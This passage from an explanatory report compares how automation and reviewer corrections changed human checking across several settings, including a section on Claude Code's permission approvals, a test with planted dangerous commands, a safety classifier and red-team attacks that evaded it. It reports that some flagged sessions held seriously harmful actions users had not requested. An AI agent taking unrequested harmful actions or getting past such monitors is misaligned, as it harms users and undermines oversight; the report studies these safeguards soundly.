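Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean someone caught a mistake. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted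 the agent more from the beginning.

Neither figure shows how many harmful actions got through. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of this, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results, along with those of an automatic classifier that judged the same commands:

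| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

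Anthropic was testing its own product, and a developer whose own files are at risk would probably pay more attention than a paid tester. But real users approve 97% of permission requests. Although most requests are harmless, the test makes it hard to believe that users check them carefully. By contrast, users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. They may disagree with plans more often, but they may also pay more attention to one substantial decision than to hundreds of small ones.

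Anthropic then made the classifier the default for most individual and team accounts. The agent asks for manual approval only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent itself decides to ask. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker than the test because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another AI model graded the harm.

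Corrections improved the classifier, but they came from professional attackers rather than users. The safety company Apollo Research shared attacks that had got past the classifier with Anthropic, which strengthened it in response. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were artificial, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the share of harmful actions the classifier misses in ordinary use.

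### Whether corrections lowered the load

In most of these cases, people did less checking because someone changed a rule, a threshold or a default setting.

| Case | Reviewers' work | What changed it | Evidence on escaped errors | Part played by corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | Readings fell 44% | One triage rule | Interval cancers stayed within a limit set in advance | Probably none |
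| Iowa chemistry tests | Share checked fell from 60% to 0.5% | More detailed rules | The release rate doesn't show them | No automatic learning |
| Iowa blood counts | Share checked fell from 12.2% to 6.5% | A higher threshold and a new platelet method | Checks of 570 past samples revealed nothing new | Past reviews justified the threshold |
| Zhongshan's new rules | Reports held fell 48% | Limits based on past results | Rose from 203 to 442 in 20,996 reports | No direct part |
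| Opioid documents | Lawyers read 76%, or about 4% with the later variant | A ranking or classifier that learned from decisions | Recall on an expert's sample | Central |
| Software company | Load per reviewer doubled, while the share reviewed fell from 89% to 68% | More code, AI reviewers and automatic approval | Only reversals and later fixes | None apparent |
| Claude Code | Approvals became less common with experience, then optional by default | Users' choices and a new default | Planted commands in a test | Attackers' findings improved the classifier |

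None of these studies isolates the effect of corrections on reviewers' workload while also measuring the errors that escaped review. The document comparison comes closest, because all the methods worked on the same collection and an expert's sample showed what each one missed. But both active learning tools learned from the lawyers' decisions, and no version kept its first ranking throughout, so the results don't show how much reading the learning saved.

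Some of the simulations described earlier do control what the system learns. Vishwakarma and colleagues, for example, could track how many inputs went to experts and how many the system wrongly accepted as the experts' feedback moved the threshold. They could do this because they already knew every right answer, and their simulated experts never got tired or followed the machine's suggestion.

A trial in a working organisation would randomly assign similar cases to two versions of the same system, only one of which would learn from reviewers' corrections. Both would use the same rule for setting the threshold. Auditors would check a random sample of the outputs each version released, without knowing which version had produced them. The organisation could then compare the two versions on reviewers' hours and errors in released outputs.

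Such a trial is feasible for a large organisation. If 1.4% of unreviewed outputs are wrong under the fixed version, reliably detecting a rise to 2% under the learning version takes about 7,300 audited outputs from each version. At 350 audits a week per version, that would take 21 weeks.

Complaints and appeals can't replace the audits, because they also produce selective labels. A social media user can appeal if software removes their harmless post, but has no reason to complain if it leaves their harmful post up.
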